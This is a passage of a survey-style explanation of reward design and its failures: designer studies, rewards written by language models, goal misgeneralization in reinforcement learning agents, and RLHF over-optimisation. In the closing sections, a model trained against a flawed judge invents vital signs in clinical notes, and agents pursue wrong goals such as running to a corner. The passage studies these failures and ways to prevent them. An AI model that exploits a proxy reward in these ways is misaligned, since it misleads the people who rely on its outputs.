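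The regret figure compares a robot that infers the true reward from several proxies with one that takes a single proxy literally, so it combines the effects of dividing the task and of inference. To separate these effects, Ratner and colleagues also treated the joint reward as evidence, as if the designer had written the same proxy for every map. This lowered its regret in the grid study, so inference helps even when the designer does not divide the task. Separate design still had lower regret in both studies (p < 0.001). Since both versions use the same kind of inference, the remaining difference comes from dividing the task.

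In the grid study, participants always did the separate condition first, so they had practised on the maps before they attempted the joint design. This probably made the advantage of separate design look smaller than it was, though fatigue could have had the opposite effect. The robot-arm study varied the order and reached the same conclusions.

A more serious limitation is that participants saw the target path and only had to turn it into weights. A designer normally has to decide what good behaviour looks like, and may not notice when the robot falls short of it. The sliders also covered every feature of the true reward, so no participant could omit one the way Alice omitted night flights.

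### When dividing the task helps

Three follow-up studies on the grid, each with 80 people, tested which maps suit separate design. Across them, separate design took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret on average.

One study varied how many of the five kinds of terrain appeared on each map. Separate design did better when maps had three or four kinds, but the two methods were about equal when maps had two or all five. When every map has all five, the designer has to balance all five weights in each proxy, so dividing the task makes it no simpler. When each map has only two, the trade-offs are easy enough to handle for all the maps at once. The pattern was clearest in the ease-of-use ratings, and the differences in time and regret were not statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

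Another study varied the number of maps from three to nine. Separate design had lower regret and higher ratings overall, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five maps, the number in the original study.

The third study varied how many rewards would reproduce the target path. Participants finished a map faster when many rewards reproduced the path, but regret in new environments was lower when few did.

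A variation on the flight example shows why. Suppose Alice would pay 3 dollars to avoid each hour of flying at night. One training menu has an 8-dollar flight with no night hours and a 6-dollar flight with two. She prefers the first, and any penalty above 1 dollar an hour makes the assistant buy it, so she might stop at 50. Another menu has three flights:

| Price | Night hours | True score |
|---|---|---|
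| 12 dollars | 0 | −12 |
| 8 dollars | 1 | −11 |
| 6 dollars | 2 | −12 |

Here the assistant buys the best flight only if the penalty is between 2 and 4 dollars an hour. Alice has to set the penalty more carefully, but the one she settles on will be close to her true penalty. If a test menu then offers a 20-dollar flight with no night hours and an 8-dollar flight with one, the assistant correctly buys the 8-dollar flight for any penalty between 2 and 4. With a penalty of 50, it buys the 20-dollar flight, for a regret of 9.

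Maps with few acceptable rewards are more informative but harder to design for. Designing a reward for each map separately significantly lowered regret on maps with many acceptable rewards, but the improvement was smaller and not significant on maps with few. The method should work best when each map is easy to design for on its own but few rewards work on all of them.

### Experts designing a driving reward

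After its tests with simulated designers, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* reports a study of 14 robotics experts from the researchers' institution. The experts designed rewards for the same lane-merging task, but had no target path to copy and aimed for the driving they preferred. They had 10 minutes to get used to the features, then designed rewards over four rounds. The new environment in each round was chosen by the assisted method, at random, or by a ranking of apparent difficulty.

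Without a true reward, He and Dragan could not calculate regret. They instead counted how often the car broke seven rules:

- driving too fast;
- driving too slowly;
- accelerating or steering too sharply;
- hitting another vehicle;
- hitting an obstacle;
- leaving the road;
- driving in the wrong lane while merging.

Experts given environments chosen by the assisted method produced rewards with the fewest violations on average in the deployment environments. They also rated their earlier rewards as behaving worse in the environments the method chose than in those that merely looked difficult, so the method was better at exposing faults.

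The number of violations is only a rough substitute for regret. Each time step on which the car breaks a rule counts once, so five steps of speeding count for more than one step of hitting a traffic cone. Some violations are justified, such as braking hard at the sight of an accident. The rules also miss bad behaviour such as tailgating, and the environments experts rated as the worst failures included near misses that broke no rule. The study therefore suggests that the method helps real designers, but it doesn't measure how much true reward they gained.

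### Trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Designers generally test each attempt by training an agent, so they may end up with a reward that suits one learning algorithm but works badly with others, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

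The study used a version of the hungry-thirsty grid from Singh and colleagues' work. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by the true score of agents that learned from them, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Among 107 rewards tested with four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, so a reward's success with one algorithm did little to predict its success with another.

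In a study of whether people overfit in practice, 30 participants had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were PhD students. They could train agents as they worked, and the designers of the ten best final agents received a bonus. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards.

Booth and colleagues then used three standard algorithms to test every reward each participant had tried. They counted a participant as overfitting if a rejected reward beat the final one by at least 20,000 points with any of the three. This was true of 15 of the 22 people (68%) who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in an easy layout. With one algorithm, a participant's rejected reward scored 138,092 and their final reward scored 1,031.

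These totals cover 5,000 training episodes, so the threshold is a difference of only four steps per 200-step episode. Participants who tried more rewards also had more chances to cross it. The proportion would probably be lower under a stricter definition, but the difference can be large. With one participant's rejected reward, the agent spent about 28 steps per episode not hungry, compared with 0.2 for their final choice.

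### The same reward in a harder layout

The study also directly tested rewards in different environments. The food and water were in different corners, and their positions changed at random each time a participant trained an agent. Participants had to write one reward for all the layouts. The researchers used a planning algorithm to find the best policy for each final reward, so the choice of learning algorithm did not affect the result.

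Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) led to the best possible behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) did when they were in opposite corners. These figures measure how often the rewards failed, but not how much regret the failures caused.

One participant's reward shows how distance matters:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1 |

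An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 per step without ever eating. Going to the food can earn more, but the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and cannot eat until it drinks again. In the smaller of the study's two grids, food and water are between 3 and 9 steps apart. The agent reaches the food before becoming thirsty 73% of the time when the distance is 3 steps and 39% of the time when it is 9. Under this reward, the 3-step trip is worthwhile but the 9-step trip is not, so the agent stays by the water when the food is 9 steps away.

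The most common cause of such errors was that participants rated how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up. Of the 30 participants, 83% did this at some point, and only 30% mentioned the effect of accumulating reward. Another participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, which earns 0.3 on nearly every step, although the numbers look reasonable as ratings of the four states. Almost all participants (97%) also added rewards or penalties beyond the true score, although every available algorithm could have learned from the true score alone.

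Booth and colleagues see the failures in harder layouts as support for inverse reward design, because the failures show that a written reward is better treated as evidence of what the designer wants than as an exact specification. Their results also cast doubt on the assumption that a designer's mistakes are random, since a designer who rates states one at a time tends to make the same kind of mistake in every proxy. The researchers suggest studying these systematic errors and including them in the inference. The results come from one small grid with four numbers to set, so the proportions may be quite different for other tasks.

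### Helping designers check a reward

A designer could check a reward without training an agent by testing whether it ranks examples of behaviour correctly. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures this. With no ties, it is

(pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / (total pairs)

A reward that agrees with an expert on 12 of 15 pairs of trajectories has a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), people used the coefficient to choose between finished rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) instead asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All 11 saw 15 pairs of video clips, the expert's preference for each pair, and the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient.

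Agents trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The coefficient also reduced reported workload by 30%, but participants who saw it still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Muslimani and colleagues tested the rewards in the same landing task, so the results do not show whether better agreement on the clips leads to lower regret in a new environment.

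Choosing the environments can also make comparisons more informative. *CRED* (2026) selects both the environments and the pairs of trajectories that people compare in them. In a study with 25 participants, the rewards it inferred for a tabletop robot had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true reward, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two alternatives. The researchers' instructions defined the true reward, as in the divide-and-conquer studies.

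### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write a reward from a description of the task, but a more detailed description does not always improve the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this with Gemini 3 on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and traffic control. They gave the model no description of the true reward, a description a careful person might write, or a very detailed one based on the true reward's code. They then used the same coefficient to measure how well the resulting reward ranked 500 trajectories.

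For insulin dosing with a true reward that puts health first, the scores were 0.16, 0.27 and 0.21 respectively, with standard errors of 0.17 to 0.29, so the detailed description made no clear difference. In traffic control, it got a perfect score of 1.00 when the true reward was average speed alone, but 0.17 when the true reward also included safe distances.

Their alternative has the language model propose a few features, then compare imagined outcomes that differ in at most two of them. For example, it might judge whether fewer critical cases under a long, strict lockdown are better than more cases under looser rules. The answers determine the weights, so nobody has to choose all the numbers at once. With the same two descriptions of the insulin task, this raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.84. On the harder traffic task, it was no better than writing the reward directly when the model had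 the realistic description.

These scores measure how well a reward ranks a set of existing trajectories. Because of the cost, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train agents on the rewards. An agent that optimises one of these rewards might find a trajectory unlike any of the 500, with a high proxy score and a low true score, as happened with the deceptive Mirage reward.

Some goals need a different form of reward, however well they are described. Suppose a robot should wash the dishes before mopping the floor. A reward that depends only on the present state and action cannot express this order unless the state records what the robot has already done. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), a language model therefore writes two rewards. One is for choosing the next subtask given the previous one, and the other is for how to carry it out. Agents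 trained this way followed people's instructions better than agents trained with a single reward of the usual form.

The usual cycle of writing rewards, training agents on them and revising the best one gives very uneven results. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average candidate failed, so finding a good one took several runs. The ranking of candidates can also change during training. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *RHYVE* that comparing rewards while the agent was still weak was unreliable on a difficult robot-arm task. Switching during training from a hand-designed reward that gave frequent feedback to one closer to the real task raised the final success rate from 2% to 16%. The same schedule raised peak success from 21% to 64% with one set of model-written rewards, but only from 15% to 21% with another.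 Like Booth and colleagues' rankings, these results show that a reward's performance depends partly on the agent that learns from it.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for systems in which a language model writes rewards, and found that only four clearly helped across tasks. It then combined a few simple choices into two new methods, which ranked first and second on 21 tasks and still led when the tasks used to develop them were excluded. This shows that a procedure for designing rewards can work on new tasks. Because the language model writes a new reward for each task, the result does not show whether any particular reward would work on a new task.

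The same work raises doubts about judging a reward by watching the agent. Human ratings of whether the agent completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's score for robot-arm manipulation, but at only 0.36 for simulated care tasks and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Part of the disagreement for humanoids comes from the faulty benchmark reward. But force and speed are also hard to judge from video, and the researchers expect language models to have the same difficulty with the same video.

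Researchers usually test model-written rewards in the environment they were written for. For example, *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the best reward as the one that leads to the highest score after training in that environment, and searches for it on 17 control tasks. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers new environments, but uses an automated search to adjust the reward instead of a person or a language model. The search trains agents in a few environments and chooses the reward that leads to the best scores in separate validation environments. On simulated robots, the resulting agents did as well in unseen test environments as in training, while ordinarily trained agents did much worse. However, the dynamics differed only slightly between environments. The search also requires the true score in each validation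 environment, which a designer who has forgotten part of her true reward cannot provide.

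## Tests of agents trained by reinforcement learning in new environments

A designer can write the right reward and still get an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a simulated mouse trains in mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is almost always in the top-left corner. A policy of going to the corner earns nearly as much as one of going to the cheese, so training may produce either. If it produces the first, the mouse will still run skilfully to the corner whenever the cheese is somewhere else.

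A mouse trained with the cheese in the corner shows goal misgeneralization if it still goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. A mouse that got stuck against a wall would also earn nothing, but because it lacked skill. Unlike an agent that perfectly optimises a wrong proxy, the mouse that goes to the corner scores badly on the same reward it was trained on, so testing it with the cheese away from the corner reveals its regret.

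### First demonstrations

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the first examples. One agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this much less common.

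Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. A third agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, even though half were useless.

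The variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. In a replication of the CoinRun experiment, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues spread cheese over a region near the corner of a maze, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

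A single training run can produce two different wrong goals. The algorithm in these experiments trains a policy together with a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, the policy kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

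### Average reward and largest regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues divide environments into two kinds to explain the problem. In a non-distinguishing environment, such as a maze with the cheese in the corner, every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the true one. In a distinguishing environment, some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal has a regret above a chosen threshold C. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, but not those where walls cut the cheese off completely, because every policy then gets no reward.

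Training normally aims for the highest average reward over the training environments, but it never finds exactly the best policy. Suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. By the first theorem, if the share of distinguishing environments in training is at most ε, one of these policies is optimal for the wrong goal. Its regret is more than βC in a test where a share β of the environments is distinguishing.

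For example, suppose the tolerance is 1%, 0.5% of the training mazes are distinguishing, the mouse can always reach the cheese, and rewards are not discounted. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 1 in 99.5% of the mazes and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.995. The best possible average is 1, so the mouse's regret is 0.005, which is within the tolerance of 0.01. If 90% of the test mazes have the cheese elsewhere, the mouse's average falls to 0.1 and its regret rises to 0.9.

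The theorem shows that training can end this way, but not how likely this is. Even if the share of distinguishing mazes in training exceeds the tolerance ε, the mouse may still miss the cheese in some of them. A mouse with an average training regret of at most ε can have an average regret in the distinguishing mazes as high as ε divided by their share. For ε = 0.01 and a share of 2%, this limit is 0.5, so a mouse that misses the cheese in half of these mazes would still be acceptable. With a share of 10%, the limit is 0.1.

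The alternative is to minimise the largest expected regret over all possible mixtures of environments. An agent can use the same minimax principle to plan under an uncertain reward, but here the reward is known and the environment varies. By the second theorem, any policy whose largest expected regret is within ε of the minimum has a regret of at most ε in every test mixture. The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 1 on a mixture of mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so setting ε to 0.01 rules it out, however rare such mazes are in training.

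The proof relies on the policy seeing the whole maze, which lets a single policy do the best thing in every maze. The smallest achievable maximum regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of mazes, including the test mixture. If the agent can't see everything relevant, the bound must also include the regret that no policy can avoid. The theorem covers only environments that training can draw from. Getting within 1% of the best in the worst case is also much harder than getting within 1% on average.

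Maximising the lowest return instead would not have the same effect. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected training mazes by low return, about 80% of the selected mazes had cheese the mouse couldn't reach, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The mouse learned almost nothing from them. Selecting mazes by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero wherever no policy can succeed.

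### Results in grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the wrong goal is to go to the dish. The third is a version of the task with keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on mazes that were nearly all distinguishing. They compared three training methods:

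- Domain randomisation draws training mazes at random, which corresponds to maximising average reward.
- Prioritised level replay estimates the agent's current regret on randomly drawn mazes and keeps a list of 4,096 with high regret for it to practise on.
- ACCEL does the same, but also makes small random changes to the mazes on the list, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point.

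With domain randomisation, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share of distinguishing mazes in training reached about 10% in the corner and key worlds and about 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of training mazes were distinguishing, and some succeeded with a smaller share. The regret-based methods worked because they kept high-regret mazes on the list, so the agent practised on distinguishing mazes far more often than it would have by chance.

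The results depended on how well the method could estimate regret, which requires knowing the best possible return. One version estimated this as the highest return the agent had achieved in the same maze. Another calculated it exactly with a path-finding algorithm. With the exact calculation, ACCEL was highly robust in all three worlds, even when only 1 maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

With the cruder estimate of regret, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the key world. The distinguishing mazes there have few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return by luck. The estimated best return is then too low, so these mazes appear to have little regret and ACCEL drops them from its list. This is a serious weakness because regret can rarely be calculated exactly outside small grids.

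Regret-based training also failed when the distinguishing mazes were too rare to get onto the list. When there were none, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could move the cheese. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training may lead to goal misgeneralization whenever two goals are indistinguishable in the training environment. An agent in *CoinRun* (2023) learned the correct goal from levels that always had the coin at the end, but it also kept learning in the test levels, without reward information. Some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents performed well on average but still missed the cheese in some positions.

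The extra runs needed to estimate regret roughly doubled the computing time. Giving domain randomisation more training did not close the gap. In the dish world, at the lowest shares, domain randomisation with 1,500 million steps still did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The thresholds of 1% and 10% are specific to these tests. In the dish world, for example, the researchers gave the agent the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, to make the wrong goal easier to learn. When they gave each position once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares.

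### Predicting which goal an agent learns

When several goals are consistent with an agent's training, the one it learns depends on what its network picks up most easily and what it has learned before. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this with 108 agents that learned to reach a coloured shape in a maze. Most then trained on a second shape. In the tests, each agent faced all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

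The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young used each agent's choices in some of the pairs to score the objects for that agent. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had favoured colour, preferring the yellow gem to the red line. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second.

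Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the goal's value to a fixed target by increasing the values of its features. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at zero and all features are equally easy to learn. The table compares an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross with one trained on a black cross alone.

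| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross alone | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At the start of the second stage, the black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape, so training only has to add another 2. The agent therefore learns to value black less than it would have without the first stage. After this stage, the red cross is worth 5 and the black cross 4, so the model predicts that the agent will prefer its old goal to the one it trained on last.

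In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. With 57 parameters shared among 298 agents, it predicted their choices better than several simpler models. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it could also predict the choices of agents with two. However, a version that did not account for the order of the stages did nearly as well. All the agents used the same kind of network and learning algorithm, and they trained only one agent for each training sequence.

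### When the reward is wrong in rare environments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing environments, however rare they are. Suppose instead that the designer has only pictured cheese in the corner, so she gives a reward of 1 for reaching the corner. Under that reward, a mouse that runs to the corner has no regret in any maze. A search for high-regret mazes would find none, and the true regret would remain.

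Regret-based training could even increase the harm. If Alice's proxy omits her dislike of night flights, an assistant that hesitates to buy cheap night flights has high regret as measured by the proxy. The method will then train it on menus with such flights until it buys them reliably. More generally, the search tends to select unusual environments, where the designer is least likely to have checked her reward.

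Inverse reward design (IRD) addresses errors in the reward, but it does not settle how an agent will learn to act on the inferred rewards. In Lavaland, a planner worked out the route directly, whereas a neural network trained on an inferred reward can learn the wrong goal even if the inference is perfect. Regret-based training addresses errors in what the agent learns from the reward, so it complements IRD.

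Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the reward as uncertain in rare environments. A designer could also check her reward in the environments the search selects before the agent trains on them, which would resemble assisted reward design.

### Choosing where to demonstrate

If the agent infers its reward from demonstrations, it can choose the environments in which it sees them. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have it choose the environment E that gives the highest value of

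min over π of [average of regret(π; E) over the posterior]

Under a criterion called maximin Bayesian regret, the agent calculates the average regret of the best policy it could follow in each environment with its present knowledge, then asks for a demonstration in the environment where that average is largest.

Suppose a square of lava is worth either 0 or −10 points, with equal probability, and the agent can choose among three maps. On each map, it can cross the lava to save some points or take a detour.

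| Points saved by crossing | Average regret of crossing | Average regret of the detour | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The agent asks for a demonstration on the second map, where it would lose the most reward by not knowing the value of lava. On the third map, crossing is best whatever the value of lava, so the agent would learn nothing about that value from the demonstrator's choice. If the lower number is zero in every available environment, posterior-mean planning is optimal in all of them.

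Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested their method in a maze with three goals and some lava. A demonstrator who always starts in the same maze goes to the nearest goal, so repeating the demonstration reveals nothing about the other two. Their method moved the obstacles between demonstrations, and it located all three goals and most of the lava after two demonstrations in each of three mazes. Three randomly generated mazes were not enough to find all the goals, and some random mazes had no route to any goal.

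They then tested a larger maze and three simulated robots, called Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. The method could choose from 20 environments with different walls, gravity or body features. The algorithm used here infers a single reward rather than a posterior, so they treated the rewards inferred separately from each environment as the set of plausible rewards. They trained new agents on the final reward in ten unseen environments and scored them by the true reward, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for the demonstrator.

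| Source of the 50 demonstrations | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen by regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Environments chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |

Demonstrations from several environments helped all three robots. Choosing the environments by regret helped in the maze and with Swimmer, but random choice did better with the other two robots, though by less than the uncertainty in the results. Agents that copied the demonstrator's actions scored 22 or less on the first three tasks, but 130 with Swimmer, where the changes to the environment hardly affected which actions worked. The method needs much more compute as it selects more environments, because the number of policies it must train grows with the square of the number of environments.

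Villin and colleagues instead choose environments by estimating how sensitive each one's best policy is to the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods, including Kleine Buening and colleagues', to learn a reward that transferred equally well. Their guarantee for dynamics outside the available set includes an error that more demonstrations cannot remove.

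### Training a new agent on a learned reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested their rewards by training new agents on them. This is stricter than a common test, in which researchers learn a reward while training an agent on it, then judge the reward by how well that same agent behaves. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues froze rewards learned this way and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents often scored poorly on the true reward, even though the environment was the same.

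In one experiment, McKinney and colleagues learned a reward for HalfCheetah from comparisons between short clips of behaviour, which a program judged by the true reward. They varied how much the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. More training improved the original agent but worsened the performance of new agents trained on the learned reward. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled agent mostly produces clips of good behaviour, so the learned reward contains little information about how a beginner should improve. A new agent starts as a beginner, so it immediately visits states that the data barely cover.

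The problem was easier to see in a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agent seldom went outside, so the learned reward was mostly guesswork there, and it was sometimes very high for an outside cell. Several new agents went to such cells and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five separately learned rewards removed these failures, because the five rarely had the same large error in the same place. The original agent's performance hardly changed, so watching that agent would not have revealed which reward was better.

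The effect of extra training did not appear in the small grid, and the researchers warn that the remedies may not work on larger problems. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) had found that a learned reward can depend on irrelevant features of an image. In one altered environment, such a reward gave the wrong values but still led to good behaviour. In another, it would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

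Later results are more encouraging for rewards made by repairing one that a person wrote. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* repeated McKinney and colleagues' test with its repaired rewards for traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. New agents reached nearly optimal performance in all three tasks. Training them for more steps than were used during the repair improved the results for pandemic restrictions but worsened them for insulin dosing, so the researchers advise using the same number of steps.

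Their other experiments also suggest that coverage matters. A randomly initialised network worked about as well as a sensible policy as the reference for the comparisons. Results depended on how well the reference policy covered states and actions that the agent's own policy did not. But when the initial reward was a random network, the method could not repair it well enough to produce nearly optimal behaviour, so it needs a written reward that already contains some information about what the designer wants.

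## Language models optimised against imperfect rewards

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make its answers more useful, usually with one of two kinds of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the score it gives an answer is the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on code the model wrote.

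Both rewards are proxies, because the learned score depends on which answers people happened to compare, and tests cover only the cases their author thought of. These gaps usually matter for a robot only after it moves to a new map, but they can matter for a language model even when the prompts stay the same, because training changes its answers. The more the answers change, the less they resemble the ones on which anyone checked the reward.

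### How a good predictor becomes a bad target

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) illustrates this with a model that can give three answers to a prompt. The true reward is an answer's acceptability, the probability that it is good enough to use. The proxy is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score, which measures a feature that people favoured when comparing answers but that doesn't make an answer acceptable.

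| Answer | Probability before training | Acceptability | Spurious score | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy gives its highest reward to C, the worst answer. A developer who checked the proxy on typical answers would still be satisfied, because its correlation with acceptability is 0.88 over the answers the untrained model writes.

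RLHF usually maximises the average proxy reward minus λ times a penalty for straying from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' answers. If training finds the exact optimum, then

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(proxy reward / λ)

With a small λ, the model moves further towards the answers with the highest proxy reward. Applying the formula to the example gives these results:

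| λ | Probability of C | Average proxy reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Mild training helps because it mostly replaces B with A. Stronger training replaces A with C, and acceptability falls below its starting point while the proxy reward keeps rising. The geometric account of over-optimisation predicts this rise and fall in acceptability. Measured against the 0.9 that always giving answer A would score, regret first drops from 0.157 to 0.039 and then climbs to 0.499.

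Gans suggests leaving the model broadly capable where possible, generating several answers and choosing among them with a separate scorer. If the developer's priorities change, she can then adjust the scorer without retraining the model. He proves that a model strongly optimised for one weighting of, say, helpfulness and harmlessness does worse under another weighting than a system that chooses afterwards, provided the two weightings favour different answers. But choosing afterwards doesn't fix a wrong score. If the model in the example generated 100 answers, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was C, and the proxy would select it.

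### Choosing which answers experts should check

A developer can improve the proxy by having experts score some answers. Developers usually choose a random sample of the current model's answers, but C would rarely appear in it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which answers the experts should score instead. In their setting, a language model is a cheap judge. The developer collects a limited number of expert scores, revises the judge to fit them, and then trains the original model using the revised judge.

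They define regret relative to the model that training on the true reward would produce, and they count the penalty for straying from the original model as a cost. Their main theorem is

regret ≤ (β/2) × C × (recalibration error)

where β is 1/λ. The recalibration error is the variance of the difference between the revised judge and the true reward, over the distribution from which the experts' sample comes. C is the coverage factor. To find it, consider every model that training could produce from the revised judge, the true reward or any mixture of the two. C is the largest ratio, for any answer, between its probability under one of these models and its probability in the experts' sample. If training could make an answer common that the experts almost never see, C is very large, and even a small average error allows a large regret.

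Suppose 2% of a model's medical notes contain invented findings. That share might stay at 2% or rise to 90%, depending on which of several plausible rewards we train the model on. If the experts see notes from the original model, C can be as high as 0.90/0.02 = 45. Envelope sampling, which Dandapanthula and colleagues propose, first takes the highest probability that each kind of note could have under any plausible reward, which here is 0.98 for sound notes and 0.90 for invented ones. It then rescales these numbers to add up to 1, giving a sample with 52% sound notes and 48% invented ones. This lowers C to 1.88, the smallest worst-case value that any way of sampling can achieve, and makes the bound on regret 24 times smaller for the same recalibration error.

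The developer must still decide which rewards are plausible. Dandapanthula and colleagues include every reward that differs from the current judge by a limited amount, both on average and at most. The envelope then depends only on how likely each answer is after training on the current judge, which leads to a practical procedure:

1. Train a copy of the model on the current judge, faults and all.
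2. Draw answers from the copy, and keep each one with a probability that is higher for rarer answers.
3. Have experts score the answers that remain.
4. Revise the judge to agree with the experts.
5. Train the original model on the revised judge.

If the second step would discard nearly everything, the developer can instead fine-tune the copy with a bonus for unlikely answers. Either way, the developer deliberately has the copy exploit the judge so that experts can see how it does so. Assisted reward design similarly shows the designer environments in which her proxy may fail.

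Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on clinical notes that a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote from transcripts of medical visits. The judge scored each note for completeness, so it rewarded notes that included vital signs nobody had mentioned. A stronger language model stood in for the physician and scored just eight notes, and another rewrote the judge's criteria to match those scores.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the stand-in physician |
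|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after scoring ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after scoring envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the harm from training, but quality was barely higher than before training. Since the reference scores came from a language model, the experiment doesn't show that physicians would agree.

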